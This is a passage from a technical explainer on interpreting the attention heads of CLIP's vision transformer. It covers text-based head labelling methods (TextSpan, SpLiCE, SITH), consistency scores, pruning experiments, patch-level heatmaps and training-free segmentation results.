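| (−3, 11) | −3 | 11 | 4.2 |
| (−3, 9) | −3 | 9 | 3 |

TextSpan still chooses "red", because the variances of the three columns are still 9, 1 and 6.12. Adding a constant vector to every contribution shifts all the inner products with a given text by the same amount, which doesn't change their variance. A researcher who went by the largest inner product would instead conclude that the head encodes roundness.

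This protects TextSpan from a constant on the image side only. The text directions have a common part as well. If each is the sum of a shared vector s and its own vector d_j, then a contribution c has the inner product

c · (s + d_j) = c · s + c · d_j

with text j. When the head's contributions happen to vary along s, the term c · s changes from picture to picture by the same amount for every text. All the scores then include variation that has no connection with what the individual texts describe, and the first text chosen gets the credit for it. Subtracting the average text direction from the whole pool before running TextSpan would remove this term. The printed algorithm does not do so.

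SpLiCE (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) corrects for both constants. It describes an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few texts from a large vocabulary, with no negative weights. This could not work on the raw vectors, because the text directions lie in a narrow cone, any such sum of them stays in the cone, and the image embedding lies outside it. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average text direction from each text's. The weights then describe how the image differs from an average image. To rebuild the original embedding, SpLiCE adds the image average back.

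TextSpan gives one list for each head, based on how the head's output varies over thousands of pictures. SpLiCE gives a separate list for each picture and uses the whole embedding, so it doesn't show what each head contributed. The centering step works with either method.

### Mixing texts and labelling the weights

A pool of a few thousand sentences will always lack some descriptions. One remedy is to generate new phrases with a language model during the search and keep those along which the vectors vary most. Another is to use a fixed pool but describe each direction with a mixture of texts.

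*From Weights to Concepts* takes the second approach and illustrates the need for it with a direction that stands for "a red apple". If the pool contains only "apple" and "red", labelling the direction with its nearest text captures only one of the two, while a weighted sum captures both. The method, called SITH, also differs from TextSpan in that it gets its directions directly from the head's W_VO matrix, without running any images through the encoder.

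SITH splits W_VO by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a list of paired directions:

W_VO = σ_1 (u_1 → v_1) + σ_2 (u_2 → v_2) + … + σ_64 (u_64 → v_64)

For each pair, when a token has a component along u_i, the head adds a component along v_i to the class token, multiplied by the strength σ_i. Text can describe each v_i after it is projected into the shared space. This gives 64 descriptions per head, whereas TextSpan gives one list. Before comparing the directions with text, SITH corrects for the modality gap in the same way as SpLiCE.

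SITH finds the mixture for a direction with COMP, a variant of matching pursuit, which is a greedy method that adds one text at a time to reduce the part of the direction not yet explained. The usual version often selects texts that reconstruct the direction well but are barely related to each other. COMP gives a text a higher score if it resembles those already selected, and a parameter λ sets the weight of this resemblance.

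*From Weights to Concepts* examines the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, as Gandelsman and colleagues did, so the two sets of labels can be compared. For L22H7, the first four texts from TextSpan describe winter, spring, autumn and summer. The strongest direction that SITH finds in the same head gets the texts "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", with weights between 0.17 and 0.19. Both methods associate the head with seasons, although they start from different evidence. They aren't fully independent, because both use CLIP's text encoder to choose labels, and any peculiarity in how it represents winter would affect both.

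The bonus for similar texts makes SITH's labels harder to assess. If a direction combines two unrelated concepts, a high λ steers COMP toward texts about only one of them, which makes the head look more coherent than it is. Running COMP with a high λ and again with λ at zero, which removes the bonus, would show how much less accurately the mixture reconstructs the direction when COMP favors similar texts.

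Working from the weights also changes which directions count as important. TextSpan ranks directions by how much they vary over a chosen set of pictures, so a head that responds mainly to X-ray images would vary little on photographs of dogs and furniture, and its labels would miss its main use. *From Weights to Concepts* presents freedom from this dataset bias as a main advantage of SITH. But a large σ_i means only that the head would respond strongly to a token along u_i. Such tokens may not occur in real pictures, or the head may give them no attention when they do. A direction with a clear name and a large σ_i may therefore contribute almost nothing to the embeddings of ordinary photographs, and checking this requires running the encoder on pictures.

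## The roles found for heads and how to test them

TextSpan returns a list of texts for each head. Someone then has to read the list and decide whether the texts share a single image property, such as color or shape. That property is the *head role*. Gandelsman and colleagues published the first five texts for the heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. Some of these lists have an obvious theme, and others look like random draws from the description pool. A role is therefore an interpretation of a few texts, and confirming it takes other evidence, such as pictures or the effect of removing the head.

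### Roles in the last four layers

These nine heads have some of the clearest themes:

| Head | Role | Sample labels |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Geography | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22H0 | Textures | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| L22H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| L22H2 | Scenes | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
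| L22H3 | Objects | "A jacket", "A helmet", "A table" |
| L22H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with cats" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| L22H11 | Colors | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |

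Gandelsman and colleagues call L21H11 a "geo-location" head and L22H2 a "location" head. L21H11 tracks the part of the world where a photograph was taken, and L22H2 tracks the kind of place it shows. Despite their names, neither head has labels about where things are within the frame, such as "an object on the left". For one picture, the strongest label for L22H13, another geography head, was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most to that label's direction covered the Eiffel Tower.

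Two of the other roles are less definite than their names suggest. L23H10's labels include both numbers of objects and written numerals, so the head could be counting objects or recognizing digits. The first of L22H8's letter labels may mostly reflect whether a picture contains writing. The share of variance that the later labels add would show how far the head also distinguishes one letter from another.

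The texture head is probably L22H0, although the main text of the paper calls it L23H12. The appendix prints the same five texts in the same order under L22H0, and two heads are very unlikely to produce identical lists from a pool of 3,498 texts, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), a later analysis of the same encoder, supports L22H0. It lists L22H0 as a "Patterns" head whose five texts all fit its label, and L23H12 is not among its top-scoring heads.

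*Pruning the Paradox* has a similar inconsistency. Its table of examples presents L23H11 as a "People" head and L22H10 as an "Animals" head. In the full lists at the end of the paper, each appears only as a color head, and the two belong to different versions of ViT-L/14. Before removing a head by its published number, it is safer to run TextSpan on your own copy of the encoder and check that the labels match.

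### Shared roles and heads without a role

Several heads can have the same role. The lists for L21H0, L21H9, L22H10 and L22H11 are mostly colors, and all five labels for each of L21H1, L21H11 and L22H13 are places. Removing one color head therefore doesn't remove color from the image embedding. A head may have the color role even if removing it has no effect on a task that depends on color, because the other three color heads can supply similar information.

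Heads with the same role may also do different jobs. L21H9 and L22H10 are labeled mostly with hues, such as blue, purple, yellow and orange. The labels for L21H0 and L22H11 are more often black and white, sepia and charcoal gray, though both lists include red. The difference could reflect a split between hue and overall tone, or be an accident of printing only five labels per head. Comparing the heads' scores on individual pictures would help decide between these explanations.

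Many heads have no apparent role, especially in layer 20, the earliest of the four layers. The labels for L20H2 are a police car, Laos, a remote alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. Those for L20H5 are Samoa, "Urban nostalgia", the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and "Serendipitous discovery". A few heads in this layer do have a theme. Four of L20H4's five labels give the number of people or subjects, and the fifth is "A photo of an adult".

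Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for heads without a role:

- *The head has no coherent property.* It may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. In this case a mixed list is an accurate description.
- *The description pool lacks the property.* TextSpan then has to assemble the head's directions from texts that fit badly, and the list looks mixed although the head is not.
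- *Several heads work together.* Their contributions may have a clear meaning only when added up, just as one digit of a phone number identifies nobody.

These explanations call for different experiments. A researcher could test for gaps in the text pool by running TextSpan again with new kinds of text. To test for cooperation, they could add up two heads' contributions for each picture and label the sum. The 64 heads form only 2,016 pairs, so it is feasible to try them all, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large for bigger groups. If neither experiment gave a coherent list, polysemanticity would be more likely but still hard to establish, because there is always another text or group of heads to try.

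Fourth, a list may look mixed only because TextSpan's later labels are less reliable than its first. A head whose output varies mainly in one way could have one good label followed by four odd ones. L23H11 might be an example, since its list begins with the letters N and J and continues with "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle".

### Looking at the highest-scoring pictures

A simple way to test a head's label is to compute the inner product of the label's text direction with the head's contribution for each picture, then check whether the pictures with the highest values match the label. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for the first label of several selected heads. To avoid showing only good examples, they also chose three heads at random and retrieved the three highest-scoring ImageNet validation pictures for each head's first ten labels. They report that the pictures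 matched the text in most cases.

If the top three pictures for "An isosceles triangle" had shown dogs and furniture, the label would have been plainly wrong. But three pictures can't show what the head does with the rest of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. Suppose a head gives a score of 9 to twenty drawings of triangles and 8 to 3,000 photographs of roofs. The top three pictures would all show triangles, although almost all of the head's high scores would belong to roofs.

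The test also covers only the labeled end of the axis. Pictures with strongly negative scores might share a property that the label doesn't describe.

The test also has no comparison. CLIP's whole image embedding can also find pictures of triangles, so a successful search doesn't show that L22H1 is specialized for shapes. Its results would have to be better than those of other heads searched with the same text. A stricter test would use pictures people have already marked as containing a triangle or not, and measure how well each head's scores separate the two groups. Without such annotations, a researcher could sample pictures from the whole range of scores and show them to people who don't know the label.

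### Scoring how well a head's labels fit together

Reading 64 lists is manageable, but comparing several encoders calls for a rule. Madasu and colleagues propose the *Concept Consistency Score*, or CCS, which they compute for each head in four steps:

1. Take the first five texts from TextSpan.
2. Ask ChatGPT for a label that covers them, after giving it five examples that the researchers labelled by hand.
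3. Ask three other language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet, whether each text fits the label.
4. Count the texts that all three models accept.

The score therefore runs from 0 to 5. The researchers call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low. Heads that score 2 or 4 fall into none of these groups.

One of the three researchers judged 100 texts from three encoders to check the model judges. Cohen's kappa between the researcher and the models was 0.81 to 0.83, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if the researcher and the models each accepted 80% of the texts, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 94%. This is a good result for the judges, although someone outside the study would have been a more independent check.

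The human check covers only step 3. It shows that a person and the language models agree on whether a text fits a label, but it doesn't show that the label describes the head. Nobody looked at pictures at any step. CCS measures how similar five texts are in meaning, and it has all the weaknesses of the TextSpan list it starts from.

It also gives high scores to vague labels. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which Gandelsman and colleagues studied, 21 of the 64 heads score 5. Four of those are labelled "Visual", "Descriptive" (twice) and "Descriptions", which would fit almost any text in the pool. The published texts for L23H9, one of the "Descriptive" heads, describe an ornate cathedral, a close-up of a reptile, a seagull, a clover and futuristic space exploration. L22H11, L22H2 and L23H10, whose roles look clear to a reader, appear in none of the three groups, so they must have scored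 2 or 4.

To remove the advantage of vague labels, one could give the judges texts drawn at random from the pool along with the head's own, then subtract the share of random texts they accept from the head's score. A label such as "Letters" would fit few of the random texts, while "Visual" would fit nearly all of them.

The same three researchers, together with Gandelsman, had earlier proposed two simpler scores in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024). The *entanglement score* is the average frequency with which heads share the same label, so it is zero if every head has its own label. The *association score* is the share of heads for which at least three texts match the label. The researchers judged these matches by hand. The table lists both scores alongside the shares of heads with a CCS of at least 3 and of exactly 5. All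 the scores cover the last four layers, which have 48 heads in the ViT-B models and 64 in ViT-L/14.

| Encoder | Training data | Entanglement | Association | CCS of 3 or more | CCS of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
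| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Both papers conclude that larger encoders are easier to interpret. The two ViT-L/14 models have the lowest entanglement and the highest association scores, and the LAION version has the most heads with a CCS of 5. CCS is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has a smaller share of top-scoring heads than the LAION version of ViT-B/16.

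The association score and a CCS of 3 or more have nearly the same definition, but for the LAION version of ViT-B/16, 8 of 48 heads qualify under the first and 37 under the second. In the human check, people and models judged a given label alike, so the gap probably arises because ChatGPT gave the heads different labels in the two studies. Statements such as "a third of the heads have a clear role" therefore depend heavily on the wording of the labels. The wording also affects how entangled an encoder looks. Calling one head "Deserts" and another "Cities" would make the same encoder look less entangled than calling both "Locations".

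Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, make less use of naming. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of a ViT-B/16, converted the resulting texts to vectors with a separate language model, and let a clustering algorithm group texts of similar meaning. From the 12 groups that it found, they kept color, shape, texture, object and location. For each head, they assign every text to the nearest group and compute the entropy of the shares p_j:

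H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

They call this measure *Concept Entropy*. A head with all its texts in one group has an entropy of 0, one with 80% in one group and 20% in another has 0.72, and one with its texts spread evenly over the five groups has 2.32. This avoids the vague labels, since "Visual" isn't one of the groups. But every text has to go in one of the five groups, so a head for another property could look like a mixture, or like a specialist in the wrong property.

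Their examples also show why a head's role is specific to one set of weights. They count layers from 1, so their object head in layer 12 is L11H7 when counted from zero, and their color and location heads are L11H10 and L11H0. *Pruning the Paradox* lists the same three roles for the same heads in the LAION version of ViT-B/16. In OpenAI's version, which has the same design but different training data, L11H7 is a color head and L11H0 is labeled "Creative".

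### Removing heads and measuring accuracy

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether heads with consistent labels matter more to the encoder. They set a head's attention weights to zero, which they call soft pruning, and ran zero-shot classification first with all the high-scoring heads pruned, then with all the low-scoring ones pruned. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In Country-211, the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that other classifiers get wrong. The number of pruned heads is in parentheses, and accuracy is in percent.

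| Encoder | Dataset | Intact | High-scoring heads pruned | Low-scoring heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | CIFAR-100 | 68.22 | 51.70 (10) | 65.38 (4) |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | Country-211 | 22.81 | 10.72 (10) | 21.79 (4) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | CIFAR-10 | 82.82 | 78.91 (13) | 75.38 (6) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | CIFAR-100 | 76.92 | 65.55 (13) | 72.51 (6) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | ImageNet-A | 37.97 | 25.27 (13) | 27.44 (6) |
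| ViT-L/14, LAION | CIFAR-100 | 83.37 | 80.07 (21) | 83.25 (3) |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | Country-211 | 26.41 | 16.38 (21) | 25.66 (3) |

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gives the clearest result. On CIFAR-100, it loses 16.5 points without its high-scoring heads and 2.8 without its low-scoring ones. On Country-211, the corresponding losses are 12.1 and 1.0 points.

These comparisons are unequal, however, because every encoder has more high-scoring heads than low-scoring ones. Pruning removed 10 high-scoring and 4 low-scoring heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and 21 and 3 from the LAION version of ViT-L/14. Dividing each loss by the number of heads gives a rough correction, though losses from several heads don't simply add up. On CIFAR-100, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 then loses 1.65 points per high-scoring head and 0.71 per low-scoring head, so the loss from high-scoring heads is about twice as large instead of six times.

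The LAION version of ViT-B/16 is an exception to this pattern. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls 3.9 points when 13 high-scoring heads are pruned and 7.4 points when only 6 low-scoring heads are pruned. Per head, pruning low-scoring heads lowers its accuracy more on four of the seven classification datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and Oxford-Pets. Two of the other five encoders also lose more accuracy on CIFAR-10 from pruning the low-scoring heads, but the difference is less than half a point for each.

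Madasu and colleagues also ran a fairer control, in which they pruned the same number of heads at random, leaving the high-scoring ones in place, and averaged the results over five draws. Accuracy fell less than when they pruned the high-scoring heads, although the gap was smaller for the larger encoders. This control corrects for the unequal numbers, but they don't report matching the random heads by layer, which probably affects the results. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the final layer, compared with one of the four low-scoring heads, and heads in the final layer might matter more whatever their labels. *Head Pursuit* (2025), which studies specialized heads in the vision-language model LLaVA, controls for this by matching the number of random heads drawn from each layer.

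Soft pruning removes the head's output while the encoder runs, so the loss in accuracy includes the head's indirect effect, which Gandelsman and colleagues exclude by mean-ablating only direct contributions. Unlike mean-ablation, soft pruning also deletes the constant part of the head's output, which later layers may depend on.

This could explain the exception. All six low-scoring heads in the LAION version of ViT-B/16 are in layers 8 to 10, before the last layer, 11. Their output passes through at least one more attention block, so they may matter mainly because later heads use it. Such a head could be important even if its labels are incoherent, because TextSpan describes only its direct contribution. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of these six heads would test this. If accuracy hardly changed, the loss from pruning them would have to come from their indirect effects or from the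 deleted constants.

Removing heads sometimes raises accuracy. On Oxford-Pets, the LAION version of ViT-L/14 improves from 54.10% to 56.12% without its high-scoring heads and to 57.16% without its low-scoring ones. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) tested CLIP on retrieval after removing one head at a time from its image encoder, and removing a single harmful head raised mean recall by up to 1.2%. A head can encode a property accurately and still hurt a task for which that property is misleading. For example, Madasu and colleagues report that pruning high-scoring heads also reduced most of their measures of race and gender bias.

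Even a perfectly controlled comparison of high-scoring and random heads would show only that heads with consistent labels are important, not that the labels are correct. Removing a color head would reduce performance by the same amount if someone had labelled it "Animals". Testing a label requires a prediction specific to it. If a head's role is geography, removing it should hurt performance on a geography task and have little effect on other tasks.

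Madasu and colleagues also ran this kind of test. Pruning the location heads in ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%, while pruning heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Pruning all ten high-scoring heads lowered it to 10.72%, so the location heads account for most of that loss. Only one of this encoder's high-scoring heads, L11H6, is labeled "Locations", and two are labeled "Settings". If the researchers pruned strictly by label, removing a single head lowered accuracy by almost nine points. This targeted pruning is better evidence for a head's role than the overall pruning results.

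The result for objects is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, pruning the object heads of a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% for the location heads and 87.22% for the color heads. The object heads matter most, as expected from their label, but only by about one point. The 87.6% baseline is higher than the 75.68% and 72.07% that the same paper reports elsewhere for its two ViT-B/32 encoders on CIFAR-10, so the setup was probably different. In ViT-L/14, pruning the object heads lowered accuracy by less than one point. Even if every label were right, the effect could be this small if the encoder had several heads for the same property.

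### The geometry of head outputs

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) studied specialization by looking at the shape of each head's outputs over many pictures. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 dimensions available, but they found that the outputs have a much simpler structure with few dimensions. If a head's output varies mostly in a few ways, a few well-chosen texts can describe most of the variation, which helps explain why short lists of labels can work.

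They also found that the outputs become more curved in later layers. Principal component analysis and TextSpan both use straight directions, and describing a curved set takes more of these than the set has dimensions. Points on a circle, for example, differ only in their angle, but describing them takes two straight directions. A head that encodes a single property along a curve could therefore need several labels. The season labels of L22H7 might be an example, since the seasons form a cycle. Nobody has shown that this head's outputs lie on a loop, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that each label stands for a separate feature.

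Basile and colleagues compared each head's first principal component with the labels from TextSpan. The two agree closely for L22H8, the letter head. Principal component analysis doesn't depend on a description pool, so close agreement means that the pool contained suitable texts for the head's main direction. Poor agreement would suggest that the pool lacked them, so the comparison could show which heads without a role are worth searching again with different texts. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites this work as evidence that heads for reading letters occur in the late layers.

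ResiDual, a method introduced by Basile and colleagues, rescales the principal components of the encoder's parts, including its heads, so that those relevant to a task count for more and the others for less. Across 70 combinations of encoder and dataset, they report accuracy comparable to that of fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's own weights. The result suggests that useful and useless information often lie along different components of the same head. If so, removing a whole head is an imprecise test of its role, because it discards both.

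They also compared the heads' roles across datasets, because a role found on ordinary photographs may not hold for other pictures. L23H10, the "counting" head, is active on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The task in both datasets is to recognize numerals, not count objects. This suggests that L23H10 responds to numerals, although it may also respond to the number of objects. Testing it on pictures with known numbers of objects and no written digits would show whether it does.

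## Mapping which image patches support a description

Head contributions describe an image as a whole. Gandelsman and colleagues also sum the same units over heads and layers to get one contribution per image patch. The inner product of a patch's contribution with a text direction measures how much that patch directly adds to the match between the image and the text. Plotting these values on the patch grid gives a heatmap for any description.

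### Drawing a heatmap

For a description with text direction t, the score of patch i is

s_i(t) = c_token(i) · t

Software enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image. Each score covers a whole patch, so the map can't show fine details such as the outline of a bird's leg.

Some patches raise the score of every text, and in a raw map they look important for all of them. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore subtract an average map, computed over the descriptions of all the ImageNet classes. This is the same as subtracting the average text direction t_avg from t:

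s_i(t) − s_i(t_avg) = c_token(i) · (t − t_avg)

The subtraction removes the part that all the text directions share, which can also distort TextSpan's labels.

In an invented example with two classes, the text direction for "Chihuahua" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "tabby cat" is (0.6, −0.8), so their average is (0.6, 0). One image patch shows a dog's head and another shows a bare wall.

| Patch | Contribution | "Chihuahua" | "tabby cat" | Average | "Chihuahua" minus average |
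|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wall | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

In the raw map for "Chihuahua", the wall is brighter than the dog. After the subtraction, only the dog's head remains.

The corrected score measures how much more a patch supports this text than it supports the average class, so the map depends on which texts go into the average. Averaging over bird species, for example, would remove most of the support for birds in general and leave the support that distinguishes one species from another. For a task other than ImageNet, it makes sense to average over that task's own texts.

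The choice of color scale and threshold can also make a map misleading. Plotting software usually stretches the scores to fill the color scale, so even a text unrelated to the picture gets a map with a bright region. A researcher can guard against this by first checking the picture's overall score for the text. To outline an object, a researcher keeps the patches that score above a threshold. Every patch's score includes a constant from the final layer normalization, and this constant can change how many patches pass a fixed threshold.

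### Contrasting two descriptions

Subtracting the map for one text from the map for another shows which regions favor the first:

s_i(t_1) − s_i(t_2) = c_token(i) · (t_1 − t_2)

In the worked example, the contrast between "Chihuahua" and "tabby cat" is 1.6 for the dog's head and 0 for the wall. Gandelsman and colleagues show examples in which the regions favoring one text are the ones mentioned in that text but not in the other.

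If both text directions have length 1, the values in a contrast map add up to the difference between the two inner products, apart from the small terms that the patch sum omits. The map therefore shows how much each patch contributes to the classifier's choice between the two classes. Evidence that supports both classes equally, such as fur in this example, cancels out, so a region can be dark in the contrast map and still contribute a lot to both scores.

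### Maps for one head and one label

Taking the inner product before summing over heads gives a separate map for each head:

s_i(t; l, h) = c(i, l, h) · t

Gandelsman and colleagues use these maps to check TextSpan's labels. With 64 heads and 60 labels per head, one picture has 3,840 possible maps, so they plot two per head, for the labels with the largest and most negative coefficients in the head's contribution. The Eiffel Tower example for L22H13, the geography head whose strongest label for that picture was about Paris, maps the label with the largest coefficient.

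This is a stricter check than looking at the top pictures for a label, because the label has to match a particular part of the picture. If the map had been brightest over the sky, the head's connection with Paris would have been doubtful. But the result would look the same if L22H13 responded to famous towers. Photographs of ordinary Paris streets, and of copies of the tower in other cities, would help separate the two explanations. The check also works poorly for properties that aren't confined to one part of the picture. A sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the map for a "Sepia-toned photograph" label could be bright almost anywhere without contradicting it.

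### The segmentation test

To measure how well the maps find objects, Gandelsman and colleagues used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet validation pictures in which people had outlined the main object. For each picture, they made a map for the description of its correct class, applied a threshold, and compared the resulting region with the outline.

The test has three measures. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 30 of them on the object, and the map marks 40 pixels, 24 of them on the object.

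- *Pixel accuracy* is the share of pixels that the map puts on the correct side. Here 24 object pixels and 54 background pixels are correct, so it is 78%.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the pixels that the map and the outline have in common by the pixels in either. It is 24/46, or 52%, for the object and 54/76, or 71%, for the background. Averaging the two gives a *mean IoU* (mIoU) of 62%.
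- *Average precision* uses the scores before thresholding. It ranks the pixels by score and is highest when every object pixel ranks above every background pixel. The mean over all pictures is the *mAP*.

A map that marks nothing would still get 70% pixel accuracy on this picture, but its mIoU would be only 35%, so mIoU is the more demanding of the two. These are the 2023 results, in percent:

| Method | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
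|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions | 54.50 | 75.21 | 81.61 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 47.47 | 69.21 | 78.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 70.27 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 65.67 | 76.05 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 40.71 | 61.49 | 72.29 |
| Attention rollout | 40.64 | 60.63 | 74.47 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 33.57 | 52.81 | 54.37 |

Patch contributions score highest on all three measures. They beat the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), which combines attention with relevance scores, by 6.00 points in pixel accuracy, 7.03 in mIoU and 3.32 in mAP. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients, comes closest on pixel accuracy, 4.94 points behind. The lead is smallest on mAP, the only measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the lead on the other two may come from a threshold that suits these maps.

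The test is also easier than it may sound, because each picture has one annotated foreground and the method receives the name of the correct class. Raw attention ignores the text and still reaches 43.83 mIoU, so a method can get much of the score by finding whatever stands out. The results are good evidence that patch contributions locate objects, but weaker evidence that the maps change correctly with the text. Pictures with several objects, each outlined separately, would test that better.

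### Training-free segmentation since 2023

Gandelsman and colleagues called their segmenter state of the art among zero-shot methods based on CLIP. They compared it with methods for explaining networks but left out MaskCLIP, an earlier method that adapts CLIP's last attention block for segmentation. Later research has mostly used a harder task, open-vocabulary semantic segmentation, which requires labeling every pixel with one of many class names. The simplest approach is to project the final state of each patch token into the shared space and choose the class name with the highest cosine similarity. This works badly because CLIP's training compares only the class token with captions, so nothing requires the final patch tokens to match text.

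In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found out why by splitting the last layer much as the decomposition does. Before the MLP, a patch token is the sum of the running total from earlier layers and the output of the last attention block. When they segmented COCOStuff images with a ViT-B/16, the sum reached 4.4 mIoU, the running total alone 0.01 and the attention output alone 11.6. A few entries of the running total had grown very large by the last layer, and they were the same entries in most patches. The patch tokens therefore pointed in similar directions, and cosine similarity barely distinguished them.

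ClearCLIP discards the running total and the last MLP's output. It also changes the attention weights. CLIP computes them by comparing one token's "query" vector with another token's "key" vector. ClearCLIP compares queries with queries instead, so each patch takes information mainly from patches similar to itself. The table gives the average mIoU over five datasets.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
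|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |

SCLIP, which changes the attention weights but keeps the running total, performs close to ClearCLIP on the smaller encoder, ViT-B/16. Its developers report 37.1, while Lan and colleagues got 35.2 when they ran it without SCLIP's rewording of the class names. ClearCLIP's advantage is clear on ViT-L/14, where the running total is much larger relative to the attention output. On ViT-B/16, removing only the MLP's output doesn't help, but removing the running total raises the average from 27.3 to 33.7, and removing both raises it to 37.5.

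By 2026, researchers were also combining CLIP with other encoders. *OV-Stitcher* (2026) describes two main training-free approaches. One replaces the attention weights, as ClearCLIP does, and the other adds features from a model such as DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without text, as ProxyCLIP does. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) and *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which cites ClearCLIP, continue this research. After their original decomposition of CLIP, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt built a segmenter from single neurons.

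The 54.50 mIoU from 2023 isn't comparable to ClearCLIP's figures, because separating one object from its background is much easier than choosing among many classes. Lan and colleagues also don't include patch contributions in their comparison. The newer methods are a better starting point for anyone who needs segmentations today. However, ClearCLIP is unsuitable for explaining an image embedding, because its maps come from attention weights that CLIP never used to compute that embedding. Patch contributions come from the unmodified encoder and add up to nearly the whole embedding.

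### Information moves between patches

A patch contribution is assigned to a token's position, but the token's content may come from elsewhere in the picture. By the time a patch token reaches layer 22, it has passed through 22 attention blocks, each of which could have added information from other patches. The map shows all of this information at the patch where the late head read it, just as the decomposition attributes an early MLP's work to the head that copies it. For example, in a picture with a dog on the left and a bare wall on the right, a head in layer 12 could copy information about the dog into a wall token, and a head in layer 22 could copy it from there into the class token. The map for "dog" would then highlight that part of the wall. This correctly records where the late head read the information, but painting over that part of the wall might leave the picture's score for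 "dog" almost unchanged.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) give evidence that vision transformers spread information in this way. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the class token, which summarizes the whole picture. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, the highest-scoring patches were mostly background. They then masked patches in the input pictures and reran the network. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking 70% starting with the lowest-scoring cut accuracy by as much as 60%. The high-scoring tokens therefore resembled the class token even though the network could classify the pictures just as accurately without the pixels at their positions.

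They also measured how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside a box drawn around the object. For OpenCLIP, the rate was 39.8% with a vision transformer and 53.9% with a ResNet. Limiting how far attention could reach in a small vision transformer raised the rate from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The higher rate supports the explanation that long-range attention moves information about the object into the background, and the lower accuracy suggests that this movement helps the network classify.

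These scores compare whole patch tokens with the class token, whereas a patch contribution includes only what the heads copy from the patch, weighted by attention. This may be why patch contributions find objects fairly well even though CLIP's final patch tokens are poor at segmentation. The masking experiment also used a classifier trained on labels, not CLIP. The 2023 segmentation results show that the late heads often copy from tokens on the object, but the results of Shi and colleagues are a reason not to assume this for any single picture.

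A researcher can test a map by covering the highlighted pixels and running the encoder again. If the score for the text barely falls, either the information came from other pixels or the picture has enough evidence elsewhere. To tell which, the researcher can cover other regions and recompute the highlighted patch's contribution. For example, if covering a dog on the far side of the picture lowers that contribution, the patch's representation contained information about the dog.

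### Artefact tokens and registers

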